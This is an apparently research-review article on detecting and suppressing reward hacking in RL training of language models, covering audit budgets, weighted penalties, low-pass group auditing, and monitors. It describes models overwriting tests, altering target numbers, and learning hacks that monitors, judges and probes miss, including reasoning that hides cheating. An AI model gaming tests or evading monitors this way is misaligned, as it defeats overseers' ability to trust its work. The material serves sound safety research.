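The verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers from the model trained with GRPO alone, so almost all of them were hacks. Dropping three quarters of the audits made the corrected model only two points worse.

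This is encouraging, but the task is tiny and suits the method very well. There was one main hack, the prompt spelled it out, and the model had already practised it, so even a quarter of the audits found plenty of examples in every batch. At Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09%, a LeetCode batch of 256 contains 0.23 hacks on average, and auditing a quarter of the passing rollouts would find one about every 17 steps, so in most steps the developer would have no examples from which to estimate H.

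When Li and colleagues applied the original version of the method while training all the parameters of a larger, three-billion-parameter model, the model collapsed within one step. They had to adapt the projection to the optimiser, the part of the software that turns gradients into parameter changes.

### Dividing by the audit probability

Developers can apply the same weighting to rewards, which takes much less machinery. If c is the reward that every hack would get under a full audit, a hack caught by a partial audit gets

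a + (c − a) / π

A hack that the audit misses keeps its reward of a, so the average reward across caught and missed hacks is c. With c = 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of −2.5 when the developer audits half of the hacks and −11.5 when the developer audits a fifth. These are the same penalties that gave hacking the same average reward as failure at those audit rates.

| Audit probability (π) | Reward for a caught hack | Standard deviation of a hack's reward |
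|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 3 |
| 20% | −11.5 | 6 |
| 5% | −56.5 | 13 |
| 1% | −296.5 | 30 |

In theory, a developer could audit 1% of the hacks and still have the right reward on average, but 99 of every 100 hacks would keep their full reward and the hundredth would receive an enormous penalty.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation then removes most of that penalty's effect. Li and colleagues prove that an advantage in a group of 16 cannot fall below −3.75. As the penalty on one rollout grows, that rollout's advantage approaches the limit, while each of the other 15, including any hacks that escaped the audit, gets about +0.25. In one of their examples, a group of eight contains four hacks and four failures, and the developer audits 28% of the passes. The average push on the hacks is almost zero, whereas a full audit would have pushed strongly against them.

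Their training runs in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment, support this. The model can pass the check there by changing the target number in its own solution. With 28% of passes audited and weighted penalties, hacks made up 19% of rollouts late in training when the software divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8% when it didn't.

A way around this is to correct the advantages after the division. The developer audits a whole group with probability π and calculates each rollout's advantage twice, once with the verifier's rewards and once with the audited ones. An audited rollout then gets

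verifier advantage + (audited advantage − verifier advantage) / π

and rollouts in groups without an audit keep their verifier advantage. For the lone hack among 15 failures, with a penalty of −2.5, those two advantages are 3.75 and −3.75. If the developer audits a quarter of the groups, the hack gets 3.75 three times out of four and −26.25 the fourth time, for an average of −3.75, as under a full audit.

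Li and colleagues credit this correction to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), whose blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* is about coding agents. By their account, Sakib's team trained no model. They took a fixed set of attempts at software tasks and measured how noisy the training signal becomes when a developer audits single attempts or whole groups, and corrects the rewards or the advantages. They also favour auditing groups with more passes, because that reduces the noise. The variance of a corrected advantage is

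(1 − π) / π × (audited advantage − verifier advantage)²

which for the lone hack comes to a standard deviation of 13, several times the size of the average push.

Despite the noise, the correction can stop hacking at audit rates where a plain penalty fails. When Li and colleagues used it on a random 33% of groups in LeetCode, it suppressed hacking in two of three runs and left it at 3.4% in the third. With 10% of groups audited, hacking fell to 0.8% in a single run. In Countdown-Code, hacking late in training was between 0.35% and 2.2%, but the models answered roughly 6 to 14 points fewer held-out problems correctly than those trained with a full audit. The correction gives the same update on average as a full audit, so the loss in accuracy must come from the randomness of the audits. Choosing the groups by how many of their rollouts pass, instead of uniformly at random, can recover most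 of that loss.

### Penalising or discarding what a monitor flags

The developer can also discard caught hacks from the update, which researchers call screening. Unlike a penalty, screening can't deter hacking, because a discarded hack doesn't push the model either way. An undetected hack has the highest reward in its group, so its advantage is never negative. Unless the developer catches every hack, training still favours hacking on average.

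A penalty can push against hacking, but when a monitor takes the place of audits, false alarms penalise honest work too. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy by flipping the true labels at random. At 90% accuracy, the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts, and each flag costs 3 points. A hack then earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.3 = 1.25. More generally, with s as the monitor's sensitivity, hacking stops paying when

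penalty × (s − false-alarm rate) > 3.5 − 1.55

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt | Smallest penalty that deters hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | none is enough |

The first three columns use the 3-point penalty. If the monitor reads a fraction f of rollouts, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by f. A 90% monitor that reads half of the rollouts therefore deters hacking about as well as a 70% monitor that reads them all.

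On problems that the model can't solve, honest attempts earn less, so the penalty has to be larger, at least 3.75 for a monitor that is 90% accurate. The penalty was too small in one early LeetCode run. The simulated monitor remained about 90% accurate, but hacks earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer, and hacking took over.

The first LeetCode experiments to compare the two methods used three runs per setting. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking near zero, while hacking rose to 0.9% with screening because correct answers that also overwrote the tests stayed in the update. With less accurate monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. In some of these runs, the monitor discarded more than half of the rollouts, so each hack it missed had more influence in the remaining batch. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced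 coding ability by about two points less than penalties did, because a false alarm removes a good answer instead of penalising it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covers the coding and medical chat environments, reports that its best methods matched the performance of models trained without the loophole and caused no significant increase in hacking, although results vary between runs.

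Wong and colleagues got less reassuring results from ten runs per setting. Most of the coding runs still ended in hacking when they penalised whatever an ordinary probe or language-model judge flagged. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had scored at least as high before training. The simulated errors were random, whereas a real monitor's errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

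The penalty was difficult to set because it could be too weak or too harsh. Penalties worth half the reward for passing the tests didn't reduce hacking, and neither did monitors set to flag very little. In the harshest setting, the penalty rose with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for passing. In that setting, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers.

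For the other two environments, the researchers made the monitors flag more rollouts, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With probes, they switched from penalties to screening. The table compares the results with those from unmonitored training.

| Environment and monitor | Change in hack rate with the improved design |
|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 points |
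| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points |

In both medical chat results, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In an earlier abstract, Wong and colleagues reported that hacking in the two environments fell from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they report only that some methods returned hacking to its level before training, and that none removed it completely without affecting performance.

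The biography probe's performance depended heavily on which hacks the model discovered. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data, but only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared as hacking became common.

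## Auditing where hacks earn the most reward

In the LeetCode runs, auditing a random third of the passing rollouts and penalising the hacks found barely reduced hacking, because the unaudited hacks kept their full reward. Li and colleagues eliminated nearly all hacking with the same penalty and budget rule by changing only which rollouts they audited, starting with the groups in which the fewest passed.

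All of their budgets are percentages of the rollouts that pass the weak verifier, not of all rollouts. In a batch of 256 rollouts, a 33% budget allows about 35 audits (14% of the batch) if 42% of the rollouts pass, and 76 audits (30%) if 90% pass, as can happen once hacking has spread.

### Why a lone hack gains the most

Suppose k of the K rollouts in a group pass and earn a, while the rest fail and earn b. The group's mean reward is b + (a − b)k/K, so each passing rollout beats the mean by (a − b)(K − k)/K. The standard deviation is (a − b) × √(k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))). Dividing one by the other cancels a − b and leaves

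advantage of a passing rollout = √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k))

If four of the 16 responses in a LeetCode group pass, the mean reward is 1.25. Each passing response earns 2.25 more than the mean, and dividing that by the standard deviation of 1.34 gives an advantage of 1.68.

| Passing rollouts in a group of 16 | Advantage of each | Total for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.7 |
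| 8 | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

The total advantage is largest when half of the group passes, but checking that group takes eight audits. A developer with 12 audits could check one group with 12 hacks, whose advantages add up to 6.7, or 12 groups with one hack each, whose advantages add up to 45.

Groups with few passes also tend to come from problems the model can't solve, where a pass is more likely to be a hack. During the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55–63% of audits in low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44–46% in randomly chosen groups. The aim here is to change what the model learns from each group, so it makes sense to read whole groups. This would be an inefficient way to estimate a hack rate, because rollouts of the same prompt tend to go wrong together.

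### A penalty that reverses the push

The reward for a caught hack in these experiments is

c = 2b − a

which Li and colleagues call the reflected penalty. It is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. In LeetCode, where a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, it comes to −2.5.

In a group with four hacks and 12 failures, each hack has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56 if the group is not audited. If the developer audits the group and gives the hacks a reward of −2.5, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68 and each failure's +0.56. If the developer only removes the hacks' extra reward, by giving them 0.5 like the failures, every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update, while hacks in unaudited groups still push the model towards hacking.

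The reward given to caught hacks made a large difference in training. One LeetCode run audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and gave caught hacks a reward of 0.5. Hacks still made up 46% of rollouts in the last ten steps, no better than the 42% in a run that audited eight random groups. When caught hacks received −2.5 instead, auditing the eight lowest groups reduced hacking to 0.04% and took about half as many audits.

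Taking the reward away works better when a group also contains correct answers. In a group with four hacks, four correct answers and eight failures, every passing answer starts with an advantage of 0.97. Giving the hacks a reward of 0 lowers their advantage to −0.56, and the reflected penalty lowers it to −1.37. Khalifa and colleagues had some success with partial penalties in Countdown-Code, where they took away 25%, 50% or 75% of the reward from every hack and kept hacking below 20%. In a group where only hacks pass, a partial penalty has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Their penalties must therefore have worked mainly through groups that also contained correct answers, and the groups with the fewest passes often contain none.

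Hacks that go uncaught in one group also affect the others, because all prompts share the same model parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny model trained on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share of hacks among accepted answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but one of the ten runs raised that average a lot, and whether the share rose or fell depended on the learning rate. Accepting an answer on some problems tends to make it more common on all of them, and rejecting it tends to have the opposite effect.

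Overwriting run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, so it resembles the shared wrong answer. Penalizing the trick in one group probably also discourages it on problems that nobody audited, which would help explain how auditing a minority of passes can stop nearly all hacking.

### Choosing the groups

The method, low-pass budgeted auditing, repeats the same steps for every batch:

1. Run the weak verifier on every rollout and count the passes in each group.
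2. Multiply the total number of passes by the budget share, such as 33%, to get the number of audits.
3. Sort the groups that have at least one pass from fewest passes to most, breaking ties at random.
4. Audit every pass in the first group, then in the next, for as long as whole groups fit within the budget.
5. Audit the first group that doesn't fit with a probability equal to the remaining audits divided by its number of passes.
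6. Give each hack found a reward of 2b − a, compute the advantages and update the model.

In an invented LeetCode batch, four of the 16 groups have no passes, and the others have 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15, 16 and 16. That makes 100 passes, so a 33% budget allows 33 audits. The first seven groups with passes take 27 audits. Six remain for the group with 12 passes, so the developer audits that group with a probability of one half.

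Now suppose that every pass in this batch is a hack. Without audits, the hacks' advantages add up to 56.6. The groups that the developer audits account for 44.4 of that on average, and the penalty reverses their push, leaving

56.6 − 2 × 44.4 = −32.2

The update therefore discourages hacking on balance, even though the audit missed two thirds of the hacks. The next table compares this with auditing whole groups at random.

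| Share of passes audited | Total advantage of the hacks, fewest passes first | Total advantage of the hacks, random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 45.3 |
| 20% | −13.5 | 34.0 |
| 33% | −32.2 | 19.3 |
| 100% | −56.6 | −56.6 |

With random groups, the total turns negative only above 50%, the same threshold as for a single hack under random audits. Real batches also contain correct answers, so the exact figures would differ.

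### When this order is the best one

Li and colleagues prove that no other plan of a certain kind does better on a single update. They measure a plan by its hack mass, J, which is the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by the group size. A lower J means a stronger push against hacking. The value of one audit in a group with k passes is

d(k) = (expected hack mass without an audit − expected hack mass with a full audit) / k

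The theorem states that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first gives the lowest expected J for a given average number of audits, under these conditions:

- The plan audits whole groups and chooses them only by their pass counts and by chance.
- Every caught hack gets the same reward.
- The likely mix of hacks and correct answers in a group depends only on its pass count.
- The value of an audit, d(k), is never negative and never rises as k increases.

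The proof is a fractional knapsack argument. Each audit in a k-pass group lowers J by d(k), so the developer should start with the audits with the largest d(k) and continue until the budget runs out. The group audited only with some probability is the last item, of which only a fraction fits in the knapsack.

The last condition can fail. If the passes in a group are either all hacks, with probability ρ(k), or all correct, then

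d(k) = 2 × ρ(k) × (advantage of a passing rollout) / K

Suppose that only 10% of lone passes are hacks, but that in 90% of groups with eight passes, all eight are hacks. An audit is then worth 0.047 in a group with one pass and 0.109 in a group with eight, so the developer should audit the group with eight passes first. This could happen with a hack that works only on easy problems.

To see how often the condition matters, Li's team tested the rule on 72 sets of rollouts from saved checkpoints of the two environments. Each set covered about a thousand prompts, and the team scored it in two ways, giving 144 cases. Low-pass auditing was the best whole-group plan in 123 cases and within 0.0004 of the best in the other 21.

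The theorem doesn't apply if auditors read the rollouts before choosing what to audit, or if they audit only part of a group. If the software skips the division by the standard deviation, a similar result holds for audits of single rollouts too. Neither result guarantees anything about a whole training run, in which each update changes the next batch.

### The LeetCode runs

The main test trained only a small set of parameters added to Qwen3-4B, a common way to save memory. Each run started from step 80 of an unaudited run, when 24.2% of rollouts were hacks, and lasted 40 steps. The audit budget was 33% of passes, and caught hacks got −2.5. The table gives the results for three random seeds.

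| Choice of audits | Hack rate in the last ten steps | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08%, 0%, 0.16% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Whole groups at random | 36%, 52%, 45% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Single rollouts at random | 46%, 50%, 56% | about 2,650 |
| No audits (one run) | 53% | 0 |

Targeted audits brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. Under the same budget rule, they also took about half as many audits as either random method. Li and colleagues audited about 13% of the 10,240 rollouts in each run with the targeted method and 25% with random groups. As hacks disappeared under targeted auditing, fewer rollouts passed and the number of audits fell, while the number of passes kept growing under random auditing.

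The difference carried over to 119 test problems. Models from the runs with random groups hacked in 49–62% of their answers, compared with at most 0.3% for models from the targeted runs and 14.9% for the starting model. The two methods produced models that solved about the same number of problems, so a developer who measured only coding ability would have missed the difference.

The hack rate also understates how often rollouts overwrote the tests, because it leaves out those that also solved the problem. With those included, 84–95% of rollouts overwrote the tests late in the runs with random groups, compared with less than 0.4% in the targeted runs.

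### How small the budget can be

Targeted auditing still worked with a budget of 20% of passes, leaving hack rates of 0.12% and 0.27% late in two runs. With a budget of 10%, it failed in both runs, and hacks made up 40% and 45% of rollouts. The threshold for this model and environment is therefore between 10% and 20% of passes.

Lowering the budget from 20% to 10% saved very few audits. A run at 10% used 801, while the runs at 20% used roughly 800 to 900, or 61–63% as many as at 33%. Hacking persisted at 10%, so there were always plenty of passes to audit.

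Li and colleagues made a 10% budget work by multiplying the change an audit made to each advantage in a group by 3.1. Auditing a lone hack normally lowers its advantage from 3.75 to −3.75, but with the multiplier it falls to about −19.5. They measured that a full audit would change the starting model's hack mass 3.1 times as much as a 10% audit did, and used that ratio as the multiplier. In a single run, this reduced hacking to 0.04% with 456 audits, or 4.5% of all rollouts. At five minutes per audit, that would take 38 hours, compared with about 113 for a typical run with the 33% budget.

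A heavier penalty was less reliable. With a 10% budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks, hacking fell to 2% by about step 20, then climbed to 10% by step 40. When the team continued training, hacking reached 45% within another ten steps. With a 33% budget, a lighter penalty of −0.25 was enough in one run, as would be expected given the division by the standard deviation.

### Countdown-Code and the cost of noise

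The second test trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B in the arithmetic environment. Khalifa and colleagues had found that this model hacks on about 60% of problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, always by changing the target number. The audited runs started when 25.4% of rollouts were hacks and again lasted 40 steps, with 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. The budget was 28% of passes. A pass earns 1.2 and an ordinary failure 0.2, so the reflected penalty is −0.8.

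Li and colleagues compared targeted audits with a full audit and with the two weighted corrections from the previous section, which divide by the audit probability to match a full audit on average. The last column shows how much more accurate the targeted method was on 1,000 test problems. A negative number means the other method did better.

| Method | Late hack rate | Audits per run | Lead of targeted audits, in points |
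|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | below 1% | about 1,400 | – |
| Full audit | below 2% | about 5,000 | −2.1, 0.0, +2.2 |
| Single rollouts, weighted rewards | below 1% | about 1,300 | +6.1, +11.8, +7.3 |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 0.35–2.2% | about 1,400 | +8.0, +11.5, +10.0 |
| Random groups, plain penalty (one run) | 50% | 2,368 | +5.3 |

The targeted method roughly matched a full audit while using 28% as many audits. In some runs with weighted corrections, many answers reached the length limit before they were finished. These cutoffs explain little of the runs' lower accuracy, because doubling the limit corrected only nine of the 1,779 unfinished answers from the weighted runs.

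The full audit didn't lose accuracy, which supports the explanation that noise in the weighted corrections caused the accuracy loss. Targeted auditing produces much less noisy updates, but they are biased because it usually skips groups with high pass rates. In these runs, the bias did less harm than the noise.

One run gave low-pass groups a higher chance of an audit and kept the weighted correction. It recovered 6.8 points of accuracy and ended 1.2 points behind the targeted method. To set the audit chances, the team first audited all 5,250 passes in a separate set of a thousand groups. That is more than three times as many audits as the training run used, so the method doesn't reduce the total number of audits unless a developer can reuse the results.

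Other methods did worse. An adaptation of Moya and colleagues' projected correction let hacking rise to 65%, though the original's mathematical guarantees don't apply to the adaptation. Training only on the audited groups stopped hacking, but the model gave no answer on 34% of test problems, nearly always because it ran out of space.

A plan based on advance knowledge of which passes were hacks needed only 648 audits to match the targeted method. No developer has that information, but the result suggests a reasonably good monitor could cut the number of audits further by helping to choose the groups.

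### Predicting the outcome before training

The sign of the hack mass, J, can be measured before a run begins. Li and colleagues sampled rollouts from the starting model on about a thousand prompts and calculated what J would be under each audit plan. A negative J predicted late hacking below 2%, and a positive J predicted at least 10%. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs.

The most convincing evidence comes from 16 runs for which the team recorded a prediction beforehand. Thirteen predictions held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. Always predicting success would have been right for ten of the 16, so the hack mass added some information. But the runs cover only ten designs, several repeated with new seeds, and all in the same two environments. The team didn't compare the method with a simpler rule.

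The method's predictions matched 20 of the other 23 runs. The three runs it got wrong all used a penalty of −11.5 with a 40% budget. It also failed for the continued run in which hacking returned. It predicted a hacking rate below 10%, but the actual rate was about 40% by the end.

The size of J is a worse guide than its sign. The team designed a rule that audited parts of groups. Throughout one pair of runs, it produced a more negative J than the targeted method, but it left hacking at 48%, compared with 31% for the targeted method. When several rollouts in a group contain nearly the same hack and only some are penalized, the choice of which to penalize adds a lot of noise to the update. The researchers couldn't establish whether this noise caused the rule's higher hacking rate.

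A developer could use the sign to rule out a budget that is clearly too small. This requires auditing the passes from about a thousand prompts, which costs more than the training audits if people do the auditing.

### What the experiments leave open

The models had three and four billion parameters, and nearly all the runs stopped after 40 steps. Results from a short window can be misleading. In one run, hacking fell to 2% and later returned. An obvious next experiment would be to continue the successful runs for several hundred steps.

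All the runs also began after hacking was well established. With a 20% budget, targeted audits nearly eliminated hacking when training started from step 80, but left it at 31% in a run that started from step 120. Li and colleagues also found that hacks can shift away from the groups that targeted audits check. When caught hacks only lost their reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and the groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than random groups.

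Auditing from the beginning of training might work better. If the first hack appears on a problem that the model can't solve, it will be the only pass in its group, so the developer will probably audit it. A first hack on an easy problem would probably go unaudited, but it would also gain little. The experiments didn't test this, and at Qwen3-4B's starting hack rate of 0.09%, nearly all the early audits would be of honest work.

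Low-pass auditing also can't bound the hack rate, because in most training steps the groups with many passes have no chance of being audited. A developer who needs a bound has to add some random audits.

The results also depend on accurate audits. In both environments, the audit was an exact automatic check that the model could not influence. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, using verifiers with different known flaws. Random errors mostly diluted what the model learned. A verifier that consistently failed to catch irrelevant reasons did more damage, because the model padded its explanations with them. Its score from that verifier reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

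An audit that consistently misses certain hacks could steer a model towards them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, penalised a model in Countdown-Code for one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. The model stopped doing that and instead removed the rule that it may use each number only once. This second hack rose from 1.6% of rollouts before reinforcement learning to about 26%, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

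## When the model adapts to the monitoring

Once a developer uses audits or monitors to set rewards, training adapts the model to the monitoring as well as to the tasks. Some guarantees that were derived for a model that doesn't adapt to monitoring still hold, but others fail without any sign of a problem in the charts.

### What random selection still guarantees

Suppose the model has finished a batch of N rollouts, of which K are hacks. The software stores the batch where the model can't alter it, and only then draws n rollouts to audit. K is fixed by then, though unknown, and every set of n rollouts is equally likely to be drawn, so the hypergeometric formula for the chance of a clean sample still applies. It applies whether the model spread the hacks out or put them all on one prompt, and whatever its reason for producing them. The model could also have chosen the number of hacks at random.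 But if the chance of a clean sample is at most 5% for every intolerable value of K, it is also at most 5% when K is picked at random from those values. From a large batch, 299 clean audits therefore exclude a 1% hack rate at 95% confidence, even if the model was trying to deceive the developer.

A similar argument covers a whole run. Let the software audit each finished rollout with probability f, using a fresh random draw every time. Each hack then escapes with probability 1 − f, whatever has happened before. The chance that the model produces K hacks before an audit finds one is at most

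(1 − f)^K

This limit holds even if the model has learned from every earlier audit and times its hacks as it likes. At a 1% audit rate, for example, it has at most a 5% chance of committing 299 hacks without being caught. The betting tests also remain valid, because each bet stays fair or unfavourable as long as the hack rate at that moment is within the limit being tested.

All this assumes a sound audit, meaning one whose verdict is right no matter how the rollout is written. Running a problem's real tests where the model's code can't touch them comes close to this, but having a language model judge the rollout does not, because the rollout's text can influence the judgment.

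### Selection that the model can predict

A developer might save effort by auditing the same tenth of the LeetCode problems at every step. Penalties would then teach the model to stop hacking on those problems. If it could recognize them, it could keep hacking on the rest, and the audits would show a hack rate near zero when the true rate was as high as 90%.

If audits covered only a list of a hundred problems, Qwen3-4B would probably not learn the list, and some of the penalty's effect would spread to other problems. A broader pattern would be easier to learn, such as auditing only one programming language or only short rollouts. Training can pick up on any feature that correlates with selection for audit, because hacking tends to earn lower rewards when that feature is present. This can happen even if the model has no information about the audits.

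Even partly predictable selection makes hacks harder to catch. If the hacks end up in rollouts that have a 0.1% chance of selection instead of the intended 1%, it takes 2,995 hacks rather than 299 for a 95% chance of catching one. The remedy is to draw a new sample after every batch, using a random number generator outside the training environment. The problem is worse if the software can never select some rollouts, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that more capable models might find and exploit even a small gap in monitoring.

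### How training favours hidden hacks

A monitor can lose sensitivity even if the model doesn't intend to evade it. The monitor flags some kinds of hacks and misses others. If each flag brings a penalty, the kinds it flags become rarer. The kinds it misses still earn the full reward for passing, so they become more common, and this change in the mix lowers the monitor's sensitivity.

Suppose that visible hacks start at 1% of rollouts and hidden hacks at 0.01%. With each step, training multiplies the odds of a hidden hack against honest work by e^0.1, or about 1.105, and divides the odds of a visible hack by the same number. The hidden hacks start at odds of about 1 to 9,900, so they reach even odds after

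ln(9,900) / 0.1 = 92 steps

| Step | Visible hacks, as the monitor reports them | Hidden hacks | True hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 23 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 46 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 69 | 0.001% | 9% | 9% |
| 92 | below 0.0001% | 50% | 50% |

The penalty reduces hacking for the first 23 steps. After that, the hacking rate measured by the monitor keeps falling while the true rate rises. The assumed speed isn't extreme. Hacking in the LeetCode runs rose from 0.09% to 24.2% in 80 steps, a factor of about e^0.07 per step, and Prime Intellect's rewarded word "silver" spread by a factor of roughly e^0.23 per step.

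Random audits would reveal the problem earlier. With 256 rollouts per step, auditing 1% of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden hack by about step 71. The model would have produced 299 hidden hacks by then, and they would make up roughly a tenth of rollouts. Auditing 5% would bring that forward to about step 54, when around 2% of rollouts would be hidden hacks. This is the main reason to keep some random audits running alongside a monitor that reads everything.

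The same selection can happen without any penalty, through the developer's own decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 training runs learn a visible hack, 20 learn a hidden one and 20 learn neither. If the developer discards every flagged run, 40 models remain, and the share with a hidden hack rises from a fifth to half. Baker and colleagues point out a milder version in their own work. OpenAI used flagged rollouts to decide which environment bugs to fix first, which leaves in place the bugs that only unflagged hacks exploit. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence that this made hacks harder to see.

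### How long a clean sample stays valid

An upper bound on the hack rate applies to the model that produced the sampled rollouts. Suppose a developer samples 299 rollouts from one checkpoint, finds no hacks and rules out a hack rate of 1% or more. If the odds of hacking can grow by a factor of up to e^0.1 per step, the bound rises to 2.7% after 10 steps, 6.9% after 20 and 50% after 46.

To keep the bound below 5% throughout, the developer would have to repeat the 299 audits every 16 steps. In the LeetCode runs, 16 steps produce 4,096 rollouts, so the developer would have to audit about 7% of all rollouts, far more than the 0.6% needed to bound the average rate over the whole run.

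These figures assume a limit on how fast the hack rate can rise, but nothing guarantees one. If a new environment exposes a loophole that the model can already exploit, the rate can jump in a single step. Training can also make the monitor's measured sensitivity out of date. If a monitor catches 87% of hacks, 343 rollouts without a flag rule out a hack rate above 1%. If training has since cut its sensitivity to 20%, the same rollouts rule out only rates above 4.3%, and at 2% sensitivity, only rates above 43%.

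### OpenAI's experiment on penalising reasoning

Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that sensitivity can collapse this way. They trained a model, less capable than OpenAI's best at the time, to fix small code repositories with some failing tests, and rewarded it for passing all the tests. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers counted a rollout as cheating if its code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

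The monitor was GPT-4o, which read the model's reasoning but not its actions. In the baseline run, the monitor didn't affect rewards. In the other run, a rollout earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it.

Cheating rose steadily in the baseline run, but the model wrote openly about it, and by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. When the monitor was part of the reward, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. It still cheated at a substantial rate, but its reasoning in those rollouts looked like ordinary work, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

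A developer without a separate measure of cheating would have seen more passing solutions and hardly any flags, just as if the model had learned to solve the tasks without cheating.

The team then used the monitor to filter the trained models' answers, drawing up to 32 attempts at each task until one passed. Early in training, the model with the monitor in its reward did better than the baseline model, with more honest solutions and no more cheating. From about a quarter of the way through, the monitor-trained model's accepted answers were cheats on a quickly rising share of tasks, while the baseline's share stayed low. Midway through training, the baseline model often failed to produce any acceptable answer in 32 attempts. But GPT-4o remained useful as a monitor for the baseline model, which had never trained on its verdicts.

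The set-up made hiding fairly easy. The hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. Monitoring the actions as well could have revealed the edited tests. Baker and colleagues think that complex hacks may be much harder to perform without visible planning, at least for now.

### Evasion or drift

Wong and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B adapted to monitoring even with its reasoning turned off, so the adaptation couldn't have come from written planning. When they penalised answers that a language-model judge flagged, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. Several answer features associated with the judge's mistakes also became more common among hacks, with one rising from 5% to 29%.

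Wong and colleagues then had three other judges, not used in training, read the same rollouts, and found that their accuracy had fallen by 30% to 34%. A second judge held in reserve may therefore not provide an independent check, because it may share the first judge's blind spots, which the model will already have learned to exploit. More capable judges held up better, although all four had scored about the same before training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason helped one of the two models tested and hurt the other.

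The study separates two ways a probe can fail. The model can come to favour hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, or its internal activations can change so that the probe scores the same text lower. To measure the second, the researchers ran the same text through the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first adopted hacks that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant.

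A probe trained on hacks from the first three LeetCode runs eliminated hacking when the researchers repeated those runs, and its scores didn't shift. It also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but its scores fell by 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale, a shift at least as large as with an ordinary probe. So a low hack rate during training doesn't prove that the probe still works at the end.

Researchers disagree about what causes the shift. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, trained models against deception probes. It found that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a probe, and that an ordinary reward penalty changes what the model writes rather than its internal representations. Wong and colleagues argue instead that a reward penalty is enough to shift a model's representations.

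One of the Obfuscation Atlas researchers replied with follow-up experiments on the LeetCode models. The experiments used a 20-point quiz to measure how far the model's answers endorsed overriding the tests. According to the researcher, a model that trains on its own hacks comes to treat hacking as less deceptive, so a deception probe gives it lower scores because what the probe measures has changed.

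| Model | Shift in probe score on hacks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned on hacks from the probe-penalised models | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned on less obvious hacks that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where imitating the hacks reproduced the whole shift without a probe in that training. The model therefore need not have learned to target the probe. But the probe penalty had selected the hacks that the model imitated, and the shift was larger with the penalty than without it, so both sides could be partly right.

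Which explanation is right hardly matters for the developer's bound, since sensitivity falls either way, but it matters more for the remedy. If a penalty causes the shift, taking the probe out of the reward should prevent it. If hacking itself causes much of the shift, even a probe that never affects a reward will lose sensitivity once hacking spreads, and the second row suggests that this happens. In that case, the developer has to keep measuring the probe's sensitivity on hacks that random audits find in the current model.

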